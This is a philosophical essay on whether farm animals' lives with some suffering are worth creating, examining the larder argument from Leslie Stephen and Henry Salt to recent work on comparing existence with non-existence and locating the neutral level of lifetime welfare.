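# Are Animal Lives with Some Suffering Worth Creating?

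## How buying meat decides which animals are born

Farmers breed nearly all the land animals that people eat, because they expect to sell the meat, eggs or milk. If people bought less beef, farmers would raise fewer cattle. The ethics of buying meat therefore depends partly on whether a farm animal's life, with its pains, pleasures and early end, is worth creating. Writing on the ethics of diet has mostly dealt instead with how farmers treat these animals while they live and whether anyone may kill them.

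### From the shop back to the farm

Buying a steak affects animals that have not yet been bred, since the animal it came from is already dead. *Can We Eat Animals Whose Existence Depends on It?* (Heikkinen, 2025) describes how a sale signals demand to producers, who respond by breeding more animals. The signal reaches them through prices. Higher demand raises the price of beef, which makes cattle more profitable, so farmers raise more calves. When demand falls, the price drops and farmers raise fewer. People who buy beef therefore help to bring about whole lives, including the slaughter that ends them.

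A supermarket orders meat in batches, so most single purchases don't change its order, but occasionally one increases the order by a whole batch. A buyer who cannot tell which purchase will do this has reason to go by the expected effect. If every hundredth chicken sold triggers an order for a hundred more, each purchase adds one chicken on average.

The chain does not fit every animal product equally well. Delon (2016), in *The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry*, points out that wild-caught fish, and game that reproduces without help, would have existed whatever the customer did, so demand for them leads to their deaths but not their births. A dairy cow first gives birth at about two years old and typically produces milk until she is between four and six. Heikkinen argues that this leaves time for demand to reach the farmer during her productive life, and that the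 farmer is likely to respond by impregnating her again rather than by breeding a new cow. People who buy milk therefore affect cows who already exist. They also contribute to killing, since the industry has little use for male calves or for cows whose yield has fallen. Beef fits the chain better, and most of the philosophical argument concerns meat.

### What a vegetarian would have to believe

In *How should vegetarians actually live?*, an essay that shared Oxford's undergraduate prize in practical ethics, Thomas Sittler considers people who avoid meat because they care about harm to farmed animals. He attributes to them the belief that these animals' lives are so bad that it is better for the animals not to be born. This makes some sense, because avoiding meat works by preventing animals from existing, and someone who does it for the animals' sake presumably thinks that prevention does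 some good.

Now change the belief. Suppose vegetarians held that farm animals have lives that are "unpleasant but still better than non-existence". Then, according to Sittler, they would try to reduce the harm without reducing the numbers, for instance by supporting humane slaughter or by buying meat from free-range cows. A vegetarian who grants that a free-range cow's life is good on balance, and who still refuses to buy her meat, appears to be working against the interests she claims to serve. (The rest of the essay turns the same reasoning on wild animals.)

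In the comments below the essay, the first reader to object called the premise "hardly plausible", because ethical vegetarians could just as well believe the opposite, that killing animals is wrong because their lives are worth living. Another vegetarian wrote that taking an animal's life is unnecessary for anyone who can live without doing it, and that the badness of farm life only adds to this objection. People who think this way don't need a view about non-existence.

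One reply in the thread correctly noted that buying meat does not kill any existing animal, and instead encourages farmers to breed, and later kill, more of them. People who refuse to take part in unnecessary killing still have the same reason to refuse, whether the animal is alive now or has yet to be born. But they cannot say that abstaining from beef saves a cow's life, because that cow will never be born. Sittler's dilemma is therefore a problem for vegetarians who reason from the welfare of the animals affected, and much less of one for those who object to killing itself.

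### The pig's interest in bacon

The idea that farm animals ought to be grateful for carnivores is much older than Sittler's essay. It is usually called the larder argument, which is that eating meat is good for farm animals, or at least does not wrong them, because they would not otherwise exist.

The most famous statement of this argument comes from the Victorian essayist Leslie Stephen. The biologist T. H. Huxley had given a lecture contrasting human morality with the cruelty of nature. In *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence*, Stephen replied that species also form tacit alliances, such as the one between livestock farmers and their animals. He thought compassion for animals was the weakest argument for vegetarianism, because "the pig has a stronger interest than any one in the demand for bacon". He argued that there would be no pigs if everyone were Jewish. In his view, the pig dies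 early but gets a good sty and plenty to eat every day of its life, and so "makes a good bargain of it".

A few lines later, Stephen made a second, less often quoted claim. He expected human management to increase the total amount of life on the planet, and called this a gain for anyone who is not a pessimist. Someone could accept that the arrangement is good for the pig without accepting that the world is better for containing more life, or the reverse. Delon finds the same two readings in the modern literature. On the first, an animal is better off with a short happy life than with none. On the second, the added happiness makes the world better even if no animal counts as having gained.

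The philosopher D. G. Ritchie used the argument too, in *Natural Rights*. "If all the world were Vegetarians," he asked, would there be any sheep or cattle, well cared for and guarded against starvation?

Sources differ on whether Stephen or Ritchie made the remark first. Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, a chapter of his *Practical Ethics*, dates Stephen's remark to 1896, and so does Delon. Heikkinen quotes Ritchie first and describes Stephen as echoing him. But 1896 is the date of a reprint in Stephen's *Social Rights and Duties*, the book that most writers cite. According to its prefatory note, some chapters had already appeared in periodicals, including the *Contemporary Review*, and that magazine published the essay with the pig remark in August 1893. Ritchie's book was out by 1895, when the journal *Mind* published Henry Sidgwick's *Critical notice of David G. Ritchie, Natural Rights*,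 so Stephen came first by about two years. Ritchie all but admits that he borrowed the idea, quite possibly from Stephen, since he introduces his own remark about Jews and pigs with the words "it has been well said".

Sir Herbert Maxwell used the same reasoning before Stephen did. In March 1883 he defended pigeon-shooting in the House of Commons by arguing that a blue rock pigeon would rather live and be shot at than not live at all. The story survives in the vegetarian literature because Henry Salt, an English campaigner for animals, kept retelling it. Salt attacked the argument for nearly thirty years. He criticized Stephen's book in a June 1896 review, *Mr Leslie Stephen as Moralist*. That December, in *The Philosopher and the Pig*, he summed up the doctrine as "Blessed is the Pig, for the Philosopher is fond of Bacon" and asked Stephen and Ritchie to substantiate their claim or withdraw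 it.

In an 1896 article, Henry Salt used the phrase "the metaphysical argument" for the claim that eating meat benefits animals because it causes them to be born. He quoted the sentence in *The Sanctity of Life* (1898), a pamphlet against the surgeon Sir Henry Thompson, who had assured kind-hearted readers that eating meat promotes life. In *The Humanities of Diet*, which the Vegetarian Society published in 1914, the same sentence has "the logic of the larder" instead, and Salt also used that phrase as the title of a separate chapter. He objected that nobody can compare existence with non-existence, and that the argument would equally excuse breeding human beings as slaves.

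People kept making the argument despite both objections. By 1923, when Salt was still complaining about it in *A Metaphysic of the Larder*, the clergyman W. R. Inge had repeated Stephen's remark about the pig, with pork in place of bacon. Singer finds the same idea this century in the food writers Michael Pollan and Hugh Fearnley-Whittingstall, who both condemn factory farming and recommend avoiding its products. In *Human diets and animal welfare*, Matheny and Chan (2005) restate it as the claim that we do animals a favour by buying their meat, eggs and milk, because fewer animals would exist if we did not. They reject it, partly because many farm animals probably have lives not worth living.

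That reason for rejecting the argument depends on which version is meant. Humphreys (2014), in *The argument from existence, blood-sports, and ‘sport-slaves’*, distinguishes two. In the crude version, existence is so great a gift that it excuses whatever suffering comes with it. This fails because people value a life with something good in it, and bare existence does not compensate anyone for misery. In the more careful version, some lives are too bad to create, and the argument defends only the killing of animals who have lived well. This version therefore depends on what makes a life good enough, which requires some definitions.

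### One free-range cow

A cow raised for beef on a decent farm might spend her summers on grass with the herd and her winters in a shed. She has her horn buds burned out as a calf, and some months later she is separated from her mother. She goes lame for a few weeks and recovers. At two she travels to a slaughterhouse, where the stunning may not work the first time.

The cow's *lifetime welfare* is how well her whole life goes for her, counting both the good and bad parts. Suppose, for illustration, that the good parts come to 60 units and the bad parts to 50. Her lifetime welfare is then 60 − 50 = 10. No one can measure welfare in such units, and it is a substantial assumption that grazing and lameness belong on one scale, but the numbers are only meant to show what the terms mean. The *neutral level* is the lifetime welfare at which a life is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it,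 which is zero on this scale. At 10, the cow's life is worth living but barely good, because it contains a great deal of suffering and is only slightly above the neutral level. If the bad parts came to 70, her lifetime welfare would be −10, and many writers would call her life worse than non-existence. That phrase can describe any life below the neutral level without implying that non-existence has a welfare level of its own.

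Lifetime welfare covers an animal's whole life, so a cow may be miserable on the lorry and still have a life above the neutral level. A single pleasant summer is not enough to raise a life above that level.

An animal is a *contingent animal* relative to a particular choice if she will exist only if that choice is made. When a shopper is deciding in March whether to buy a steak, the calves that farmers will raise only if beef keeps selling are contingent relative to shoppers' choices. A calf who will be born in April whatever shoppers do is not contingent relative to those choices, even though she does not exist yet.

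Philosophers disagree about how much a contingent animal's welfare should count in the decision to create her. On the *total view*, an outcome is better the more welfare it contains, whether or not that welfare belongs to beings who would have existed anyway. Creating the cow at plus ten improves the world by ten, as long as nothing else gets worse as a result. Matheny and Chan argue, however, that even if farm animals had good lives, the resources used for animal products could bring many more animals into existence in other ways.

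The *prior-existence view* counts only the welfare of beings who already exist or will exist whatever we choose. The cow's plus ten is therefore no reason to create her. Taken literally, the view also implies that a welfare of minus ten would be no reason against creating her, which few people are comfortable with. Once she exists, however, her welfare counts in every decision about her, including whether to kill her. Utilitarians, who hold that we should produce as much welfare as possible, can accept either view. Singer says their answer to the larder argument depends on whose good they think counts.

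Unlike views that start by choosing whose welfare to add up, a *person-affecting view* holds that an act is wrong, or an outcome worse, only if it is worse for some individual or gives some individual a complaint. That individual can be an animal. If the shopper leaves the steak and the cow never exists, there is no cow to complain. If the cow exists at plus ten, it is hard to see what complaint she could have against the purchase, since she would not have existed without it. At minus ten she might well have a complaint, whereas a strict prior-existence view excludes her misery from the shopper's decision.

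### The same number, or a different number

Like Salt, Singer rejected the larder argument in the first edition of *Animal Liberation*, in 1975. According to Delon, he changed his mind while writing *Practical Ethics*, influenced by arguments about human beings that the philosopher Derek Parfit was developing in the late 1970s.

In the best-known example, as Singer retells it, a woman is about to stop using contraception when her doctor tells her that she has a temporary condition. If she conceives within the next three months, her child will have a defect that makes life significantly worse, though still well worth living. If she waits, her child will not have the defect. Parfit thought everyone would agree that she should wait. If she doesn't, and the child later reproaches her, she can answer that waiting would have produced a different child, from a different egg and sperm, so the child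 complaining could never have had a life without the defect. The *non-identity problem* is the difficulty of explaining what is wrong with a choice like hers, which creates a worse-off being that would not otherwise have existed.

Singer argues that anyone who still thinks the woman acted wrongly is moving away from the prior-existence view and towards the total view, "or something closer to it". The move away from the prior-existence view is well supported, but the move towards the total view needs care, because the woman will have one child whatever she does. Someone can believe that, when the same number of beings will exist either way, it is better if those who exist are better off, without believing anything about whether an additional child improves the world. That belief covers same-number choices like hers, but not different-number choices, such as whether to have a child at all.

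Some choices about meat change only which animals are born, while others also change how many. If a feedlot and a free-range farm get the same amount of meat from each animal, someone who switches from feedlot to free-range beef changes which cattle are born but not how many. Farmers breed one fewer cow for the feedlot and one more for the pasture, so no feedlot cow gets a better life. This is similar to the case of the woman who waits three months. Giving up beef altogether changes the number of animals born. Replacing it with chicken changes the number drastically, because a single steer yields as much meat as well over a hundred chickens.

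The distinction also separates the two policies that Sittler recommended to vegetarians who think farm animals' lives are better than nothing. A campaign for humane slaughter can spare pain to cattle that are already alive, and no puzzle about identity arises in their case. Buying free-range meat helps no animal now alive. Any good it does for animals comes from replacing a worse life with a better one or from adding a life where there would have been none, and only the total view, or something like it, counts the added life as a gain.

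## Can existing be better or worse for an animal than never existing?

In their remarks about the pig and the pigeon, Stephen and Maxwell compared an animal's life with its never having existed. Salt objected that nobody can make this comparison.

Salt granted that people who exist may feel that they would rather have lived than not. But in a passage that Heikkinen quotes, he wrote that such a person "must first have the terra firma of existence to argue from". In *A Metaphysic of the Larder*, he explained that we can call an existence happy or unhappy, but "of non-existence we can predicate nothing". A farmer therefore cannot demand gratitude from a calf for having bred it, or count its life as his side of a bargain. Salt thought that W. E. Forster had already answered Maxwell correctly in the Commons by saying that we have to consider a pigeon in existence, not one before existence.

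Arthur Conan Doyle later wrote that, from the animals' point of view, a violent death was presumably better than never having existed. Salt (1928) replied in a letter to the *Spectator*, *Benevolence to the Non-Existent*, that there is "no such thing as a non-existent animal", and so no point of view to consult. He added that our duties to animals begin at their birth.

This last claim goes further than his argument requires. Suppose a breeder knows that a piglet would be born with an incurable condition and be in agony every day until she died. Her lifetime welfare would be −100 on the imaginary scale where the free-range cow scored +10. The breeder seems to have a strong reason not to breed her, and that reason must apply before her birth to make any difference. A theory about creating animals that cannot explain this reason is probably wrong.

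### The argument against comparing

Philosophers now usually put Salt's objection as an argument in three steps:

1. One outcome is better or worse for an animal than another only if both outcomes have some value for her, whether good, bad or neutral.
2. If nobody ever creates her, nothing has any value for her, because there is no animal for anything to be good, bad or neutral for.
3. So existing is neither better nor worse for her than never existing.

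Bykvist and Campbell support the first step in *Persson's Merely Possible Persons* by pointing to other comparisons. One thing is taller than another only if both have a height, and heavier only if both have a weight. The second step depends on *actualism*, the view that an individual must exist in a situation to have any properties or stand in any relations there. Bykvist (2007) assumes actualism in *The Benefits of Coming into Existence* but admits that it is controversial.

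The conclusion implies that the piglet's life of agony is not worse for her than never existing, which sounds monstrous. It does not imply that the two are equally good for her, because that comparison would need the same two values.

The version of the argument in Philosophy Now's *The Goodness of Existence* adds a further step: harming someone means making them worse off, so coming into existence can never be a harm. On this view, the breeder does not harm the piglet by creating her. Someone who accepts only the first three steps can still say that he harms her, if it is possible to harm her without making her worse off.

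### Bad for the piglet, but not worse

Bykvist distinguishes between absolute and comparative harms. An *absolute* harm is a state that is bad for the individual in it, while a *comparative* harm is one that is worse for her than some alternative. Someone who contracts a horrible cancer suffers both. A fairly rich person who loses some money may suffer only a comparative harm, because she is still well off. Benefits divide in the same way. If treatment reduces a dying patient's pain without removing it, she gets a comparative benefit, but her state is still bad.

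The breeder harms the piglet absolutely by creating her, since he causes her to have a life that is bad for her, but he does not make her worse off than she would have been. Likewise, creating the free-range cow gives her an absolute benefit without making her better off. Bykvist uses "people" loosely to mean any beings with welfare.

Bykvist argues that something can harm a victim who would not have been better off without it, odd as this may seem. His example involves a victim who already exists. Suppose a man has to cause a woman severe pain, and he chooses the mildest pain available. He still harms her, although she would have been no better off if he had chosen differently. It also doesn't matter that the piglet does not yet exist when the breeder acts. Bykvist borrows an example from Derek Parfit in which someone leaves broken glass in the woods, and it later wounds a child who was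 not yet born when the glass was left there.

In *Eating animals the nice way*, McMahan (2008) applies the same distinction to "benign carnivorism", the practice of rearing animals humanely and killing them painlessly for food. Defenders sometimes say it is better for the diners and either no worse or better for the animals. McMahan finds both claims about the animals misleading. He argues that existing cannot be better for them than never existing, and that it is only trivially true that existing is no worse. That would be equally true of an animal in unrelieved agony, so it does little to support the practice.

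However, something can be bad for an animal without being worse for her than an alternative. Causing her to exist can be bad for her if her life is below the neutral level, which McMahan thinks is generally true of animals on factory farms. Causing an animal to exist with a good life can likewise be good for her, so he accepts that benign carnivorism is good for the animals it creates.

This helps the larder argument less than it might appear to. According to McMahan, interests arise only once an individual exists, so creating a cow cannot satisfy any interest of hers. On this view, benign carnivorism can be good for cows, but their interests give no one a reason to start it. But the piglet had no interest in not being created, either, so McMahan appeals to an impersonal reason against breeding her, one that does not rest on any individual's interests.

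McMahan has since become more willing to accept impersonal reasons in favour of creating good lives. In 2008, he thought it would be surprising if we had any such reason to create animals. But in *Are animals – and persons – morally “replaceable”?* (2025), he says there is a moral reason to create a well-off individual rather than nobody. In both papers, he denies that existing can be better for anyone than never existing. So rejecting that comparison does not settle whether we have a reason to create happy animals.

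### Giving the absent a welfare of zero

Another way to respond to the piglet case is to say that existing is worse for her than never existing. The simplest way to do this is to give non-existence a value of zero. The piglet's life is then 100 units worse for her than never existing, and the cow's life is ten units better for her.

Holtug (2001), in *On the value of coming into existence*, argues that existence can be better or worse for someone than never existing. Bykvist quotes his argument for assigning non-existence a value of zero. If someone existed but nothing good or bad ever happened to her, her life would have zero value for her, because it would contain nothing of positive or negative value. Nothing good or bad happens to a person who never exists either, so we may also give her non-existence a value of zero. Melinda Roberts also defends the comparison, focusing on lives that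 are worse than non-existence.

The philosopher John Broome objected that having no value is different from having a value of zero. Logic, for example, has no temperature, but that does not make it colder than the ocean. Holtug replied that value differs from temperature because the absence of certain properties is enough for zero value. Bykvist sides with Broome and thinks there is a deeper problem, which is that the phrase "a person who does not exist" suggests somebody who merely lacks good and bad experiences. If nothing good or bad happens to someone who exists, her life is neutral for her, but when nobody exists, there is no one for anything to be neutral for.

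Bykvist also points out that if anything neither good nor bad for someone counts as neutral for her, then the number six is neutral for everybody. Everything would also be neutral for people who never exist, so egalitarians would have to say that perfect equality requires everyone else to have a life worth exactly zero. Bykvist and Campbell report that Holtug has since given up his original definition of zero value because of a related objection, that some things have no defined value for a person. Holtug has also written about animals, and Sebo's review of the 2015 book *The Ethics of Killing Animals* praises his chapter for its defence of the comparison between existing and never existing.

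Carlson and Johansson (2017), in *Well-Being without Being?*, explain and then criticize Neil Feit's more elaborate argument that the piglet's welfare would be zero if she never existed. Feit accepts that she would have no properties in a world without her, but statements about her can still be true of that world. For example, it is true of that world that she is not in pain and that she is not enjoying herself. Feit thinks these two truths together entail that her welfare there is zero. If so, the breeder makes her worse off by creating her.

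Carlson and Johansson reply that the two truths may entail a welfare of zero only if the animal exists, and the dispute is about whether she must exist to have zero welfare. Other scales don't seem to work as Feit suggests. For example, Michael Jackson now has neither wealth nor debts, but his wealth is not zero. If it were, he would be poorer than most people in the United States and richer than some.

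A shoe feels no pleasure or pain, so it would also seem to have a welfare of zero. Feit suggests that anyone who dislikes this result can restrict the zero to things that could have had good or bad welfare at some time. Jackson would then have a welfare of zero and the shoe would have no welfare level, even though neither has any mental states. That difference is hard for hedonists to explain, because they think that an individual's welfare depends only on her mental states. Another problem arises on some theories that count friendship and knowledge as parts of welfare, because they imply that a person with neither has a bad life. Someone who never exists also has neither, so Feit's reasoning seems to imply that she is badly off, which is absurd.

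The most important objection for the ethics of meat concerns animals that nobody ever breeds. Feit denies that preventing someone from existing can harm them. Carlson and Johansson argue that he cannot avoid this conclusion, because if someone who never exists has zero welfare, and would otherwise have been happy, they seem to have lost that happiness. By this reasoning, a shopper who doesn't buy free-range beef harms the cow that farmers would have bred, depriving her of ten units of welfare. Holtug similarly thinks that, in an important sense, not coming into existence can harm someone. Most people would probably rather deny that an animal that never exists has zero welfare than believe that they harm a cow whenever they choose not to buy beef.

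Ingmar Persson tries to identify an individual for whom never existing could be neutral. He holds that there are merely possible beings, who never exist, and that never existing is worse for them than a good life. Bykvist and Campbell test this on Tommy, a child born with a painful condition who lives an utterly miserable life. If nobody had created Tommy, there would supposedly have been a merely possible being instead, with no body or location. If that being is Tommy, then something with no body could have been a flesh-and-blood boy, which Bykvist and Campbell think impossible. If it is not Tommy, then the neutrality of never existing for that being does not show that never existing would have been better for Tommy. The same problem arises for the piglet.

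### Comparing only for those who exist

We may not need to assign a welfare level to an animal who never exists to make the comparison. Salt himself allowed that someone who exists may prefer having lived. Perhaps existing can be better or worse for an animal who exists, even though nothing would have been better or worse for her if she had never existed.

Philosophers who reject the comparison often argue that if existing were better for someone, never existing would have been worse for her, which is absurd because she would not have been there to be worse off. In *Better to be than not to be?*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz deny that the comparison has this consequence. They rely on the fitting-attitudes analysis, which explains value in terms of the attitudes it is fitting to have. Bykvist discusses Rabinowicz's example of a guardian angel who cares about only one individual. If the piglet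 had such an angel, the angel would prefer, for her sake, that she had never existed, which suggests that never existing would be better for her.

Bykvist accepts that the angel would have this preference, but explains it as a wish to prevent bad things from happening to the piglet, which the angel can do only by making sure she is never born. On this view, never existing is good for her only in the way that a vaccine is, because of what it prevents. Bykvist does not count this as a benefit to her, since no one can enjoy it.

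He also argues that a comparison that holds only for those who exist is a bad guide to action. Suppose an act is wrong if it is worse for someone and better for nobody, but not wrong if it is worse for nobody. If the breeder creates the piglet, existing is worse for her than never existing, so creating her is wrong. If he does not create her, there is nobody for whom existing is worse, so creating her would not have been wrong. Whether he may create her therefore depends on whether he does, so he cannot use the rule to decide.

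The breeder could avoid this problem by instead choosing the outcome with the best balance of good and bad in the lives it contains. But as Bykvist points out, this rule does not require comparing existence with non-existence, because it uses only what is absolutely good or bad for those who exist. He also thinks he and Rabinowicz agree more than they disagree. Both hold that we cannot make anyone better or worse off by creating them, and on either view the piglet's life is bad for her.

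### Višak's claim that creation neither harms nor benefits

Tatjana Višak's *Killing Happy Animals* (2013) examines the larder argument as a defence of humane farming. According to Heikkinen, Višak claims that bringing an animal into existence can neither harm nor benefit it. If she is right, people who buy free-range beef do not benefit cows by causing them to be bred, even if the cows have good lives. The claim also helps Višak defend a form of utilitarianism in which farmers cannot make up for killing one happy animal by breeding another.

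The piglet's case is a problem for the claim, which implies that the breeder does not harm her by creating her. Heikkinen finds this very hard to defend, given the strong intuition that a life could be so bad that it would be better not to exist. Bykvist makes a similar objection to philosophers who think that benefit and harm have no place in decisions about whom to create.

If Višak is right, the piglet's pain still matters. Once she exists, her pain is bad for her, and the breeder harms her if he could relieve it and does not. But this is true only once she exists, so it does not explain why he should not have bred her. One could explain that by saying that pain is bad in itself, whoever feels it. This option is less attractive for Višak, because she wants a utilitarianism concerned with harms and benefits to sentient beings rather than with welfare as an abstract quantity. In his 2025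 paper, McMahan argues that a utilitarianism that counts only effects for better or worse on individuals cannot explain why it is wrong to create a wholly bad life, and he rejects it partly for this reason.

Still, the piglet's case does not show that Holtug and Feit are right. People naturally say that it would have been better for the piglet never to exist. Bykvist and McMahan can explain most of what people mean by this without the comparison, because a life of agony is bad for her and the breeder could have prevented it. Their account has fewer strange consequences than assigning a welfare level to animals that never exist, so it is probably better.

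### What a defender of meat-eating needs

Heikkinen thinks that people who defend eating meat can avoid most of this dispute by claiming only that an animal has no complaint against an action that causes it to exist, so long as its existence is not worse than non-existence. They then don't have to show that existence is better for the animal than non-existence, or even good for it. Heikkinen uses this premise to repair an argument by Abelard Podgorski, who holds that meat-eaters do not wrong the animals that farmers breed for them. Heikkinen argues that if no life could meet the premise's condition, we would hardly ever be justified in creating anyone. Višak's claim that creation cannot harm an animal also supports the premise, because it implies that no animal is worse off for having been created.

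The weaker premise needs careful wording, though. On McMahan's account, nobody's existence can be worse for them than non-existence, so the premise, taken literally, implies that even the piglet has no complaint against the breeder. To avoid this, a defender of meat-eating should say that an animal has no complaint if its life is not bad for it overall, meaning that its lifetime welfare is at or above the neutral level. The free-range cow meets this condition and the piglet does not. Bykvist, McMahan, Holtug and Feit could all use it to distinguish the two animals, whatever they think about comparing existence with non-existence. The condition does not settle where the neutral level lies, or whether buying meat is wrong for some other reason.

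The dispute also doesn't affect the total view, since creating the cow adds ten units whether or not existing is better for her. It doesn't affect objections to killing her either, since these rest on comparing a shorter life with a longer one, and she exists in both cases. The same is true of complaints about how farmers treat her. If a farmer burns out her horn buds without giving her pain relief when he could have, he makes her worse off than she would have been with it.

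Stephen's idea of a bargain is more vulnerable, because a good bargain leaves someone better off than no bargain would. If existing cannot be better for the pig than never existing, Stephen can say at most that the pig's life is good for it. Person-affecting views also have to change if the comparison fails, since the piglet would have no complaint against the breeder if only comparative harms counted. She can have one if absolute harms also count, but supporters of that view then have to explain why an absolute benefit, such as the cow's good life, should not count in favour of creating the cow.

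## Where a life stops being worth living

A lamb raised for meat on a hill farm lives for 180 days. She spends 168 of them grazing, sleeping and playing with the other lambs. In her fourth month she gets fly-strike and suffers for ten days before recovering. Blowflies lay eggs in her wool, and the maggots feed on her flesh. She spends her last two days on a lorry and at a slaughterhouse. Anyone who defends buying her meat on the grounds that her life was not bad for her overall has to know whether it fell below the neutral level.

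Where a life stops being worth living depends partly on what welfare is. Dusel and Wieck (2025), in *Animal welfare in non-anthropocentric cost-benefit analysis and social welfare functions*, distinguish three theories that appear in work on counting animals' interests in policy. Under hedonism, an animal's welfare consists only of pleasure and suffering. Under preference theories, it depends on whether she gets what she wants. Under objective-good theories, things such as health or freedom are good for her whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Choosing among these theories takes a value judgement, so measurements of an animal could not settle the question alone.

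### Adding up her days

Hedonists can simply subtract. Let P be all the pleasure in a life and N all the pain, taking account of how intense each experience is and how long it lasts. Then:

lifetime welfare = P − N

A life is at the neutral level when P equals N. Suppose the lamb gets 1 unit of pleasure from an ordinary day, 12 units of pain from a day of fly-strike, and 9 units of pain from each of her last two days. P is then 168, and N is (10 × 12) + (2 × 9) = 138. Her lifetime welfare is 30, so her life is worth living, although ten days of illness cancel out the pleasure of about four months of ordinary days.

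Modest changes to these assumptions reverse the result. A lamb standing in a field with nothing wrong may be content, or she may feel nothing in particular. *Positive Aspects of Welfare in Sheep* describes an animal as being in a neutral state if it is free from pain but its surroundings offer no positive experiences. If half of the lamb's ordinary days are neutral, P falls to 84 and her lifetime welfare to −54. People can easily misjudge this, because they would find a day in a field dull and a sheep may not.

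Pain may also matter more than pleasure. If each unit of pain counts k times as much as a unit of pleasure, lifetime welfare is P − kN. When k is 2, the lamb's score is 168 − 276 = −108. Her life is worth living only if k is below about 1.2. Yeates (2011), in *Is ‘a life worth living’ a concept worth having?*, thinks fly-strike would probably give a lamb a life "worth avoiding", his term for a life below the neutral level, because the suffering is so severe. He does not calculate lifetime welfare, but a k only slightly above 1.2 would be enough to support his view.

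Brown (2023) uses two imaginary lives in *Better than nothing* to show that giving pain extra weight creates a problem for the idea of a balance between pleasure and pain. One life contains 12 units of pleasure and 8 of pain, and the other contains 1 of pleasure and 2 of pain. If pain counts double, they are worth −4 and −3, so the first life is worse. But the first life has more pleasure than pain, and the second has more pain than pleasure. Anyone who gives pain this extra weight but still calls a life good whenever its pleasure exceeds its pain must therefore say that a good life can be worse than a bad one.

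Brown finds it hard to understand the obvious reply, which is to compare how good the pleasure is with how bad the pain is, rather than their amounts. That comparison is like saying that a brick is harder than a pillow is soft. We could say that some pleasure is "more good" than some pain is bad if a life containing just those amounts would be good overall, but that assumes we already know which lives are good.

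John Webster, who proposed the modern version of the Five Freedoms, a widely used checklist for animal care, objects to weighing the good in an animal's life against the bad at all. Webster (2016), in *Animal Welfare*, asks whether anyone can quantify how far "affectionate sociability" makes up for a dairy cow's chronic lameness. He thinks we should try to remedy any significant harm instead of looking for something to offset it. This is good advice for a farmer with a lame cow, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether to breed a cow who will probably go lame, because that decision requires some view about whether the rest of her life makes up for the lameness.

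### Comparing her life with a coma

Another approach, which Brown calls the empty-life definition, compares lives with one that contains no experiences. A hedonist would naturally call a life spent entirely in a coma neutral, because it contains neither pleasure nor pain. Other lives are good if they are better than that life and bad if they are worse. This solves the problem in Brown's example, since both of his imaginary lives score below zero and so count as bad. It also avoids the dispute about comparing existence with non-existence, because a lamb in a coma still exists.

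Yeates also uses non-experience as his zero point, and he gives a practical reason to take it seriously. A vet anaesthetizes an animal before opening her chest because feeling nothing is better for her than feeling the surgery, even though the anaesthetic also prevents any pleasure she might have had during it. We can likewise ask whether each hour of the lamb's life is better for her than being unconscious for that hour. Unconsciousness is clearly better at the height of the fly-strike, but being awake is better while she plays. Grazing, which takes up most of her life, is harder to judge.

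The test still requires someone to decide how many hours of grazing make up for an hour of fly-strike, but it gives them a fixed point from which to judge. Without one, regulators tend to use words like "severe" and "acceptable", which Yeates considers arbitrary.

Not everyone agrees that an empty life is neutral. Some hedonists may think that a life without pleasure is bad even if it has no pain. On that view, a life has to be better than a coma to be neutral. Brown replies that anyone who thinks a life is bad must think it contains something bad, even if that is only the absence of pleasure, so the life was not empty. But then we would have to measure how much pleasure is absent, and it is unclear how. If a theory does not derive a life's value from amounts of good and bad, we may not be able to use it to identify an empty life at all.

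### What she wants

Perhaps the lamb's own preferences should determine whether its life is worth living. Dusel and Wieck report an objection by Fleurbaey and Leppanen that hedonism is "partly anthropocentric", since mental states matter a great deal to humans but may matter less to other species. Using the animal's preferences would seem to correct this bias.

The lamb probably has no preference about her life as a whole. She wants to get to her mother or away from the dog. HuffPost's *Is "A Life Worth Living" a "Good Life?"* considers whether food animals would choose to live the same life again, and suggests that they would not. But a lamb cannot look back over six months and judge them as a person might, so anyone who answers for her is using their own view of how pain compares with pleasure.

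Scientists can still learn a lot from what animals do. In a choice experiment, a researcher might let a sheep walk into either of two pens and record which one she chooses. In a motivation experiment, the sheep might have to push a door that gets heavier each time, and the researcher records when she gives up. If a hungry animal pushes as hard for company as for food, company matters a great deal to her. *Advancing a “Good Life” for Farm Animals* (Rowe and Mullan, 2022) uses this kind of information in frameworks that assess whether farmers provide the resources that beef cattle, broiler chickens and pigs value.

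Choice and motivation tests rank the options an experimenter offers. They can show that a sheep prefers straw to a slatted floor, but she might find both pleasant or both miserable. If an animal works to escape from something, that is stronger evidence that it is unpleasant, though only compared with wherever she escapes to. The tests don't include an hour without experience as an option, and no experiment can offer a lamb 168 ordinary days on condition that she also accepts ten days of fly-strike. The tests therefore help a hedonist estimate the value of an animal's experiences, and especially rank them, but they don't show where the neutral point between good and bad lies.

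### Freedom and natural behaviour

The lamb does better on accounts that value freedom. She walks where she likes, chooses what to graze and grows up in a flock. Webster now thinks the fifth of his freedoms, to express normal behaviour, would be better called "Freedom of Choice". His greatest criticism of factory farming is that farmers control the animals' surroundings so completely that the animals can do almost nothing to improve their own lives.

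A hedonist can value this freedom because animals enjoy using it. Competing accounts hold that freedom or natural behaviour is good for the animal in itself. Yeates doubts this. He asks why behaving as its ancestors did should be valuable to an animal, and asks the same about low levels of stress hormones and high milk yields. Fly-strike is also natural, but that does not make it any less bad for a lamb.

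Objective-good accounts also need a zero point, above which a life is worth living. Suppose that freedom is good for the lamb in itself, so a shed-reared lamb with exactly the same feelings has a worse life. We could then rank the two lives without knowing whether either is worth living. For that, we would have to know how much freedom makes up for ten days of fly-strike, which is at least as hard as weighing pleasure against pain.

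### Worth starting and worth continuing

All the tests so far concern the lamb's whole life, including the part she has already lived, but whether her life is worth continuing depends only on what is still to come.

Derek Parfit argued that if a man dying in pain can decide that the last part of his life would be worse than nothing, people can judge a whole life in the same way. Brown points out that "nothing" means something different in each case. If a café runs out of ketchup, vinegar on your chips may be better than nothing, meaning better than plain chips. The last month of a life can be better or worse than nothing in this sense, because we can compare the life with that month and the life without it. When we judge a whole life, there is no remaining life to compare it with.

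The two judgements can differ, as they do for the lamb. On the day the flies strike, she has had 100 ordinary days. She still has ten days of fly-strike, 68 ordinary days and the two days at the end to come, which total 68 − 138 = −70. If nobody is going to treat her, a farmer who kills her painlessly that morning raises her lifetime welfare from 30 to 100. Her life was worth starting, but at that point it is not worth continuing. If she is left alive, she recovers ten days later, and the rest of her life is then worth 68 − 18 = 50, so it is worth continuing again.

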